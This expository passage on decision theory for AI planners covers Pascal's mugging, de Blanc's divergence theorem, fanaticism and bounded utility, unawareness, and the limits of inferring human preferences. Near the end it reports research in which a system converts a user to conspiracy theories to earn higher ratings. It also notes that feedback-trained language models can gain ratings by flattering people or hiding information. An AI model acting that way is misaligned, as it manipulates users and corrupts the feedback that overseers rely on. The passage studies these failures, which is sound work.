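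Their character Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount, shows how this leads to bad decisions. She owns a ticket for one St Petersburg game, with prizes in dollars, and a stranger across town offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate game plus $100. The trip costs $50, so she sets out. Before she can trade, she hears that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home $50 poorer. She would have gone home whatever the stranger's ticket had won, because every possible prize is finite.

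An expected-utility planner with a finite tree can't reverse itself in this way, but Lin does because she might hear any of infinitely many results. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting the independence axiom also support an infinite version of it, which Lin's preferences violate. If she foresaw her reversals, she would sometimes pay to avoid free information.

### Pascal's mugging

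Yudkowsky described a similar problem in 2007 that doesn't involve an infinite game. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger talks the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising to return the next day with an enormous reward. If the planner thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the mugger is honest, a promised reward with a utility of 10²² has an expected utility of 100, far more than the wallet is worth.

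The planner could answer that bigger promises are less believable. But this protects it only if the probability it assigns to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. The mugger can change "10^100" to "10^1000", which multiplies the promise by 10⁹⁰⁰ and adds only one character. A planner that favours hypotheses with short descriptions might lower its probability by a factor of about a hundred for the extra character, so the promise's expected value would still rise by a factor of about 10⁸⁹⁸.

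A planner known to pay would attract more muggers, and some other stranger might punish people who pay. These are sensible reasons not to pay, and they may well change the answer. But if utility is unbounded, the planner still has to weigh one tiny probability of an enormous outcome against another, and nothing it knows about ordinary life affects the result.

### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that for one broad class of planners the problem goes beyond muggers. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers a planner that, like AIXI, has to learn which environment it is in. He makes these assumptions:

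- The planner gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
- There is a computable lower limit on these probabilities. Given the program for an environment, one can calculate a positive number that its probability doesn't fall below.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of percepts.
- Utility is computably unbounded. Some program can look at the beginning of a percept sequence and sometimes guarantee a minimum utility for the whole, and these guaranteed minimums have no upper limit.

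The expected utility of every policy is therefore either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the planner can't use it to choose between policies.

The proof uses a function that grows too fast for any program to compute an upper bound on it. With all computer programs listed in order, let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs outputs before it stops. If some computable function $f$ were always at least as large as $B$, someone could write a program that finds its own position $m$ in the list, calculates $f(m)$ and outputs $f(m)+1$. That output would be larger than $B(m)$, which is impossible because the program is one of the first $m$. So $B$ exceeds every computable function for at least one input, and a small extension of the argument shows that it does so for infinitely many.

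De Blanc then turns each program into an environment that produces percepts with a utility at least as high as the program's output. This conversion is computable, so there is a computable function $q$ such that the environments built from the first $n$ programs all have probabilities of at least $1/q(n)$. For infinitely many $n$, $B(n)$ is larger than $q(n)$. Each time, some environment contributes

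$$\text{probability}\times\text{utility}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{q(n)}\times B(n)\;\ge\;1$$

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 has no finite total. Experience doesn't fix this, because de Blanc builds the environments to agree with everything the planner has seen so far.

Cancelling out these environments when comparing two policies also fails, even though the environments don't depend on what the planner does. If the policies differ in their next action, the same construction gives environments that produce value only after one action, and others that produce value only after the other.

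De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends on percepts perhaps the most questionable, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. If utility depends on something else, the theorem no longer applies, though the sum may still diverge. He also suggests using an uncomputable utility function or considering fewer hypotheses. The simplest way to avoid divergence is to bound utility. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc proved for an earlier, one-step version that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

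A real planner considers a finite list of hypotheses, so the expected values it calculates are always finite. But if its utilities have no bound, its decision can depend on which extreme hypotheses the list happens to include, and adding one more could reverse that decision.

Even with a bounded utility function, a planner may have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and requires them to be continuous for this reason. Suppose pressing a button at step $n$ has a utility of $1-1/n$, and never pressing it has a utility of 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but a planner that always waits gets 0. A simple fix in practice is to accept any utility within 1% of the upper limit, which the planner can get by pressing the button at step 100.

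### Fanaticism and its alternatives

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on infinite sums or even on expected utility. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

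Someone who prefers the last ticket to the first is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same view fanaticism. On this view, for any sure benefit and any probability, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the long shot better. To avoid this, a planner must either refuse one of the swaps, however large the prize, or have intransitive preferences. Intransitive preferences expose it to the cyclic trades behind money pumps, so most of the debate is about whether to be reckless or refuse a swap.

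#### Bounded utility

An expected-utility planner avoids fanaticism if and only if its utility has an upper bound. Near that bound, ten times as many years add almost no utility, so the planner won't accept a lower chance of a good future to get them.

Many planners have bounded utility. If each year's reward is at most 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per year, the total can't exceed 100. The philosopher Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, objects that anyone with bounded utility must at some point prefer a chocolate bar today to a thousand years of bliss in the far future. With these numbers, a planner that values the chocolate bar at 0.001 would prefer it once the bliss is more than about 1,150 years away.

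A bound on utility can also make the planner's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose the utility of $N$ billion good lives, past and present together, is $1-e^{-N}$. Historians believe there have already been 20 billion good lives, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are wrong and there have been none. The planner can either do something that adds a billion good lives only if the historians are right, or something that adds ten million only if they are wrong. The first option raises expected utility by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the second by about 10⁻⁸, so the planner chooses the second. Beckstead and Thomas use a similar story to show that a planner with bounded utility can still bet on strange, very unlikely possibilities.

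*Tiny probabilities of great value*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, turns this into an argument for fanaticism. Fanaticism follows from three principles: transitivity, that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better, and that uncertainty about distant places is irrelevant when nobody can affect them. Wilkinson adds that a planner that rejects fanaticism may rank two options while knowing that it would reverse the ranking whatever it learned about the distant past. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) critically examines both arguments. Wilkinson's point is awkward for fanatics too, since Lin also reverses her choice whatever she learns.

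Limits on how negative utility can get are harder to defend. If $N$ units of suffering have a utility of $-(1-e^{-N})$, the planner prefers a 99.9% chance of 1,000 units and a 0.1% chance of none to 10 units for certain. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of misery matter less and less in this way.

A planner that is unsure which values are right may also end up with an unbounded utility function. If the planner and each theory of value it considers rank options by expected utility, and the planner always follows the theories where they agree, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. One theory with unbounded utility is enough to make that sum unbounded, however little weight the theory has.

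#### Ignoring small probabilities

Another planner might treat every outcome with a probability below, say, one in 100,000 as impossible. But any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless particular ways for those years to go, each far less likely than one in 100,000, so the planner would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, which ignores only the very best and worst outcomes, except to break ties. A planner using it would still prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

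Risks also add up across sequential plans. The planner would accept the risk of the accident from the start of this section every time, and after 100,000 such plans the chance of at least one accident is about 9.5%. The planner can also reverse its decision partway through a plan. Suppose a ship has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a storm, and sailing on through a storm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking it. In harbour, the combined risk of sinking is one in a million, which is small enough for the planner to accept, so it decides to sail on even if it meets a storm. Once the ship is in a storm, the risk is one in a thousand, which is too high, so the planner turns back. Its preferences violate the independence axiom, and it can't rely on backward induction.

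A planner that judges each plan by 10,000 random samples behaves much like this without anyone having chosen a threshold.

#### Accepting fanaticism

The last possibility is to keep unbounded utility and take the long shots. Russell and Isaacs see the appeal of this. They discuss a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance above zero, however small, of living longer, provided the number of extra years is large enough. His preferences seem perfectly reasonable, but someone could use them to construct a St Petersburg game for him, and he would then have Lin's problems.

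Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a finite prize can be large enough to justify gambling on a tiny chance of winning it, an infinite prize justifies the gamble too, so a fanatic prefers any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite one. They imagine a civilisation that is almost certain that infinite benefits are impossible. It could use its resources to build a utopia, but if it were fanatical it would probably devote nearly all of them to research into infinite benefits, and would continue as the evidence against them accumulated. In the present world, building a good civilisation and seeking infinite benefits may coincide, because a flourishing civilisation is also best placed to find any infinite benefit that exists. Even so, a fanatic would want to prevent climate change mainly to preserve the remote chance of finding one.

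Bounded utility seems the best of these responses for a machine that has to act. It guarantees a finite expected utility and keeps backward induction intact. Russell and Isaacs prove that their infinite version of independence permits slightly more than bounded utility, such as a second bounded scale that only breaks ties on the first. The designer still has to choose the bound, and that choice determines how the planner compares very large benefits and harms.

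### Small worlds

The futures discussed so far were all in the planner's tree. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is one of the foundations of expected-utility theory, thought it absurd to expect anyone to choose a single policy for life in view of every possible state of the world, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He applied the theory to "small worlds", simplified descriptions in which each state combines many states of the full world.

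Lumping futures together is harmless only under certain conditions. In the oil problem, continuing on good rock had a utility of 120. Suppose 120 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 220 if the oil price stays high and 20 if it falls. If the planner learns the price only after production, 120 is correct. But if it learns the price before deciding, it can stop and take 40 when the price falls, so good rock is worth (220 + 40)/2 = 130. The small world gives too low a value because it leaves out the chance to stop when the price falls.

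This planner could have included the oil price if it had thought the detail worthwhile. Unawareness is a deeper problem because the planner hasn't conceived of the possibility at all. When chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, they could check whether the new gases were poisonous or flammable, but nobody considered damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have studied how a reasoner should revise its beliefs when it becomes aware of a new possibility. One proposed rule is to keep the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. The planner in the earlier blowout example followed this rule when it added the new branch and kept good and bad rock equally likely. Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule doesn't hold in general. If the planner learns about blowouts from a neighbour who drilled into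 good rock, the news may also make good rock more likely.

#### A branch for "something else"

A planner that knows its list of possible futures is incomplete can add a catch-all branch for the rest. For familiar kinds of decisions, it can estimate that branch's probability from experience. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 12 kinds of outcome have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 drilling projects, the chance that the next project brings a new kind is about 1.2%. This works only if the next project resembles the earlier ones.

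The utility of the catch-all branch is harder to estimate than its probability. The planner could use the average of past surprises, but a record of a thousand projects, like any small random sample, will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million disaster. If utility is bounded, the planner can at least calculate limits on how much the branch could add to or subtract from expected utility. With utilities between −1,000 and 1,000 and a catch-all probability of 1.2%, the branch contributes between −12 and 12.

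To choose between two plans, the planner needs only the difference in value between their catch-all branches. Suppose both plans have a 20% chance of an unforeseen outcome, and otherwise plan A is better than plan B by 10. A is then better overall unless its unforeseen outcomes are worse than B's by more than 40 on average. If the planner knows only that this difference is between −100 and 100, A's overall advantage could be anywhere from −12 to 28, which doesn't settle the choice. The planner could choose A by assuming that the unknown effects cancel out, but it would need a reason to assume that.

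In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in time, are in this position with every decision. They can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and he doesn't trust their intuitions to account for the missing ones precisely enough. He replaces ordinary expected value with an imprecise "unawareness-inclusive expected value" and concludes that it doesn't let them rank any strategy above another. He also questions strategies often called robust, such as saving resources for later, because these too may have unforeseen effects.

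In a later restatement, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni asks what would justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* replies that his standard concerns the verdict of an idealised, better-informed evaluator, and that people can sometimes predict such a verdict indirectly. For example, a weak chess player can reasonably expect a grandmaster to approve of keeping the queen, without seeing the moves that make it right. This is a fair reply where there is a track record, as in chess, but nobody has a record of how actions turn out over a million years.

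The argument is much weaker for narrower goals. A planner that manages one oil field for ten years can ignore most effects its choices might have on the distant future, because they don't count towards its utility.

#### Would greater intelligence help?

A superintelligence would presumably overlook far fewer possibilities than people do. In 1930, it might have asked where CFC refrigerants would end up and worked out the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. It could also keep better records of what surprised it and notice more quickly when something was missing from its model.

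A superintelligence would still have to leave some possible futures out of its calculations, and its own abilities would create new gaps. A more capable planner can do things that nobody has done before, and its record of past surprises is little help in predicting those. If other systems of similar ability are planning at the same time, it would have to foresee their inventions as well as its own.

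AIXI's mixture of environments comes closest to including every possible world, but that breadth is also one of the assumptions behind de Blanc's theorem. If a planner's utilities are unbounded, a longer list of possible worlds omits fewer real dangers but includes more absurd ones that could determine its choice.

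## How a planner estimates what people want, and where the estimate fails

Even with a complete list of futures, a planner working on people's behalf would need a model of their preferences to rate each one. The usual evidence for that model is what people choose, so the planner also needs a formula that relates choices to utilities.

For choices between two options, the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

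$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)}+e^{U(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal utility, the person picks each half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The planner uses the formula in reverse to estimate utilities from choices. If someone picks a library over a clinic in 80 of 100 comparisons, the library's utility is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.4. The planner can also use the formula to predict comparisons that nobody has made. If the person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, A's utility is 2 higher than C's, so the person should pick A over C 88% of the time.

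An expected-value planner has to know how much better one outcome is than another. The Bradley-Terry model estimates this from how consistently people choose, which relies on the strong assumption that people choose more consistently when they care more. Someone who is decisive about trivial things will therefore seem to care about them a great deal. If a person picks one option over another every time, the estimated difference in value grows without limit.

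The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, extends the formula to any number of options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use it in a form equivalent to

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

where $C$ is the set of options the person could have chosen. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they choose the best option more and more reliably.

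Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole courses of action. It starts with a person's observed behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it, rather than working out a policy from known rewards. Unlike simply copying the behaviour, this lets the planner pursue the same rewards in new situations or by better means. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, also learns from people but uses their stated preferences instead of demonstrations.

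Any such method needs a model of how people get from rewards to actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the three most common models, all of which treat people as optimal or nearly so. In the first, the person always acts optimally. In the second, they are more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value, but don't always choose the best one (noisy rationality). In the third, they maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions varied (maximum causal entropy).

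### Two shops

Suppose a person can buy groceries at a near shop or a farther one, and goes to the near one 70 times out of 100. The farther shop suits them better, but they are often in a hurry. The Bradley-Terry model scores the near shop higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

Another planner might assume that haste adds something to the near shop's appeal at the moment of choice, without making the trip any better for the person. It subtracts this amount before it estimates the preference:

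| Assumed effect of haste | Inferred lead of the near shop | Predicted visits to the near shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-rational choice) | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 70% |
| 2 | −1.15 | 70% |

The planners disagree about which shop is better for the person but predict the same behaviour. Another thousand visits would make the figure of 0.85 more precise without showing how much of it is due to haste. If someone asks each planner to have the groceries delivered, distance no longer matters, and the first planner orders from the wrong shop.

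Watching the person in other situations helps with part of the problem. If the two shops stood side by side and the person chose the one that used to be farther away 76% of the time, its lead without the walk would be about 1.15, so distance must account for the other 2 units. That effect still has several possible explanations. The person may really dislike walking that much, in which case the near shop is the right choice for anyone on foot. They may feel that way only when they are in a hurry, and regret it later. Or they may wrongly think that the farther shop closes early. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity, in which behaviour only partly determines an agent's world model.

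### Why a simpler explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone never rules out any set of preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's preferences, and a decision procedure, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Whatever the planner does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

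Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Several absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- The person wants nothing, and their decision procedure is a fixed set of habits.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants only to do whatever they in fact do in each situation.
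- The person is perfectly anti-rational and always does what they least want to do.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour is a million bits long. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to it. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the behaviour too. A sensible explanation must also specify which behaviour is mistaken and by how much, which probably takes many more bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it. They point out that people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, disagree about what is rational.

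Another of their results doesn't depend on that step. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and replace the decision procedure with one that pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since any chosen explanation could have a very short program in an artificial one.

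This problem is worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning. If people choose optimally, the planner can resolve most of those ambiguities by observing people in enough different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that works in new environments, even if they don't identify the reward completely. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, however, holds even for a planner that knows what the person would do in every situation, so a superintelligence that could predict people perfectly would still have the problem.

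#### Assumptions that would settle it

The planner needs normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. One is noisy rationality, which rules out the anti-rational person. It is too strong for people who repeat the same mistake, like the hurried shopper. A weaker assumption is that people are nearly noisily rational but may deviate in ways the planner can learn. Researchers have also built particular biases, such as short-sightedness, into their models and estimated the strength of those biases together with the preferences.

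In the shop example, it would be enough to assume that the person's calm judgement after the trip counts for more than their hurried choice. That assumption is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order in which questions are asked.

A planner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her move is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it is different. To use this evidence, the planner has to assume it has correctly identified what each part of the calculation represents, which is much harder in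 a brain than in a short program.

People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind. A superintelligence could presumably learn to predict very well which choices people would call mistakes. But it would still need a reason to treat those judgements as the standard for what people want, rather than as more behaviour to explain.

### How wrong can the model of the chooser be?

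Any practical model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022) examine when a planner with a wrong model still recovers rewards that have the same optimal policies as the true ones. A planner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't do this if the assumption is wrong in any way. A planner that assumes noisily rational behaviour can, as long as the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The shopper fails this condition because they choose the worse shop most often.

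If the planner also has to rank all the other policies correctly, the only error the noisily rational model can have is a wrong value of $\beta$, which is harmless because it scales all the rewards by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms this for a related method, and also covers a person whose behaviour fits a reward function slightly different from the true one. In that case, the learned rewards carry over to new environments about as well as the person's own slightly mistaken ones, apart from the usual error from limited data.

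Mistakes about the discount factor are more serious. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent to a deal that takes 900 units of reward now and returns 1,000 at the next step, because 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. A planner that thinks their discount factor is 0.91 calculates that the deal is worth 10 units to them. When it sees that the person is indifferent, it concludes that they dislike something else about the deal. If everything else at stake is worth 1 or 2 units, this error determines the result, and the error grows without limit as the deal gets larger.

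Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct preferences. They had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake about the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can be about 0.5 in the worst case. The same is true if the planner is slightly wrong about how the person's environment works. Small differences between the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction can also lead to large errors.

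#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also find that the worst case is very bad in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For problems with continuous actions, they construct hypothetical people who behave almost exactly as the model predicts but whose preferences are far from what the planner infers. These people are strange, however, because they strongly favour the exact actions the planner happened to observe and hardly ever take nearly identical ones.

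To exclude such cases, Hong and colleagues assume that the probability of each choice is strongly log-concave in the preferences. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make them more likely to choose vanilla again. Under this condition, the average squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour, so a more accurate model lowers the bound.

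They tested this in simulations, including one much like the two-shop example. An agent could stop at a nearby square with a reward of 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal with a higher reward. Short-sighted agents preferred the nearby square. The planner, which assumed noisy rationality, misjudged the goal more as the agents became more short-sighted, but the error grew gradually.

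The researchers also had ten people steer a simulated moon lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The planner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as the researchers moved its model of them from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate them. This is encouraging, but the models improved by design, because each one mixed optimal play with the imitation policy, which served as the correct answer. A real attempt to improve a model could correct one bias and add another.

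Skalse and Abate criticise the assumptions behind Hong and colleagues' hopeful result. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of preferences fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also measure error by the distance between the parameters of two reward functions, but functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite ways. They do not establish how often their condition holds.

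The two results are compatible. The simulations had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the planner couldn't explain a surprising choice by inventing some other preference. The theorems allow rewards to take almost any form, so the planner can invent preferences like the dislike of the deal. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, but the restricted set must still contain the person's true preferences, which is easy to ensure for a lunar lander but hard for a town.

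In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), treating a short-sighted person as noisily rational led to very poor estimates of what the person wanted. In many cases, though, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even with the wrong strength. Likewise, in the shop example, a planner that puts the effect of haste at 1 when it is really 2 still picks the right shop, though it estimates that the choice is almost a tie.

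### Options the person never had

The shopper may never have heard of the farther shop, in which case going to the near one isn't evidence of which they prefer. A planner that assumes they considered both makes an error that Freedman and colleagues call choice set misspecification. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two packets concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

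They tested different errors of this kind in small grid worlds, where a simulated person showed a robot a route to a goal past patches of lava. The robot inferred the person's preferences from the route and then planned its own. In each of the five classes they tested, the typical (median) loss from the error was zero, because the robot ended up with an equally good plan. The averages differed widely:

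| What the robot gets wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|
| It leaves out some of the person's options, but both have the best one | 0.04 |
| It adds options the person lacks, but both have the best one | −0.04 |
| It does both, but both have the best option | −0.001 |
| It adds options, including one better than any the person had | 0.228 |
| It does both, and the best option is one the person lacked | 2.059 |

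The error in the last row can make the robot infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person has only two routes, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other bad route and thinks several short, safe routes were available, the person seems to have chosen the worst route, and the robot concludes that they like long routes and lava. The largest loss in this class was 24.7, twelve times the average.

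Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming that people had many options, since this makes the worst class less likely. The peanut example shows that this is also risky. The researchers also drew most of the option sets in their experiments at random. When they instead simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.666.

People also discover options over time. A newcomer may use a nearby shop for a month before finding a better one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, and notes that the earlier work it reviews on imperfect choosers assumed they followed a fixed policy.

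These mistakes matter more once the planner acts on its estimate, because searching for highly rated outcomes tends to amplify errors in the ratings, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes.

### Preferences that change

So far, we have assumed that the person has one set of preferences for the planner to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people whose preferences change, partly because of what an AI system does. It extends the Markov decision process so that each action can change the person's reward function as well as the state.

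In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one has a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, and the system rates each step by Bob's preferences at the time, the totals for converting him are:

| Horizon | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 |
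| 2 steps | 0 |
| 3 steps | 100 |
| 10 steps | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best plan is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start. The system's actions can change his preferences just as they change other parts of the world, and it changes them only because this leads to higher ratings later.

A longer horizon can make it worthwhile for a planner to influence a person's preferences, because the planner loses reward only once but gains at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of problems, in which the system can change a person's preferences once and permanently, and the result of every action is certain. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the change when the horizon is long enough. With no fixed end and a discount factor $\gamma$, converting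 Bob is worth $-100+100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above one half.

But a short horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence. Clickbait gets attention immediately but makes people trust a website less later. A system that plans one step ahead always shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because of the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Shortening the horizon removes the kinds of influence that take time to work or pay off, but it also stops the system from accounting for long-term harm.

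Uncertainty about preferences can create the same incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a planner that gives a person's altered preferences only a small chance of being genuine. Suppose it can achieve 100 by the person's present preferences. It could instead give them a new taste that is very easy to satisfy, which would achieve 200 by the new preferences and 99.5 by the old ones. If the planner gives the new preferences a 1% chance of being genuine, the expected value of changing the person is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 99.5 ≈ 100.5. This is more than 100, so it changes them.

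### Whose preferences count, and when

To avoid this, a designer might rate everything by the preferences people had at the start. Carroll and colleagues show that this has problems of its own, with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes. They compare eight standards and find faults in all of them:

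| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| The person at the end | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| The person at the start | Prevents legitimate changes of mind, and makes Derek a poet |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Can't improve on that development, and may still make Derek a poet |
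| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still chooses clickbait |
| One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that maximise long-term engagement come closest to the first standard. Training language models on human feedback resembles the second, because people judge an answer after reading it. The model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information from them.

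The right standard may depend on facts that the numbers leave out. Many people would approve if the system encouraged Bob to exercise instead, even if his initial dislike and later enjoyment were just as strong. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the best policy for people whose preferences change has one correct definition. They are cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable definitions, since people manage to help each other without a complete theory.

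The 2026 paper *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting, rather than banning, a system's influence on what people want. The system could shift someone's preferences only so far and so fast, compared with how those preferences would develop under a baseline policy. This would let it influence people as a good teacher does, but would rule out rapid manipulation. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and the right one varies with culture and stage of life.

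Preferences also differ between people, and a model fitted to everyone's choices can hide this. Suppose 70 residents of a town prefer a library to a clinic by 2 units each, and 30 prefer the clinic by 6. If each resident compares the two, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 62% of the answers will favour the library. A planner that treats all the answers as coming from one person would estimate that this person prefers the library by 0.48 units. But the average of the residents' utilities favours the clinic by 0.4 units, if utilities can be compared between people. The pooled model behaves more like a vote than an average, and choosing between a vote and an average is a moral decision.

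*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for a separate model of each person. This works when each person can have a different result, such as their own answer to a question, but a town can't build a different clinic for every resident. The paper also warns that a system with a detailed model of someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them more easily, and might gradually shift their preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically useful.

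## How search magnifies mistakes about preferences

A slightly wrong preference model does little harm if the planner only uses it to rate a plan that somebody else proposed, but it can do much more harm if the planner searches thousands of plans for the highest-rated one. Errors add up along a plan, the search favours plans that the model happens to overrate, and the search sacrifices whatever the model leaves out. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

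### Errors that add up along a plan

Suppose the planner rates a plan by adding up the utilities of its $H$ steps, and never misjudges a step by more than $e$. It then misjudges the whole plan by at most $He$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the plan it chooses and $\pi^*$ the plan that is truly best, and write $U$ for true utility and $\hat U$ for the planner's estimate. Then

$$U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat U(\hat\pi)-He\;\ge\;\hat U(\pi^*)-He\;\ge\;U(\pi^*)-2He$$

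The first and last steps hold because no estimate is off by more than $He$, and the middle one holds because the planner chose the plan with the highest estimate. The chosen plan is therefore at most $2He$ worse than the best one. With errors of up to 0.1 per step, a 20-step plan loses at most 4. The loss reaches 4 only if the model is off by 0.1 at every step, overrating the chosen plan and underrating the best one.

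Unlike errors in a world model, errors about preferences don't build on each other. If the planner misjudges how much the neighbours mind today's noise, its rating of tomorrow's noise doesn't get worse. But the errors may not cancel out. A planner that underestimates the nuisance by 0.1 every day is off by 2 after 20 days, whereas independent daily errors of 0.1 with random signs would typically add up to about 0.45.

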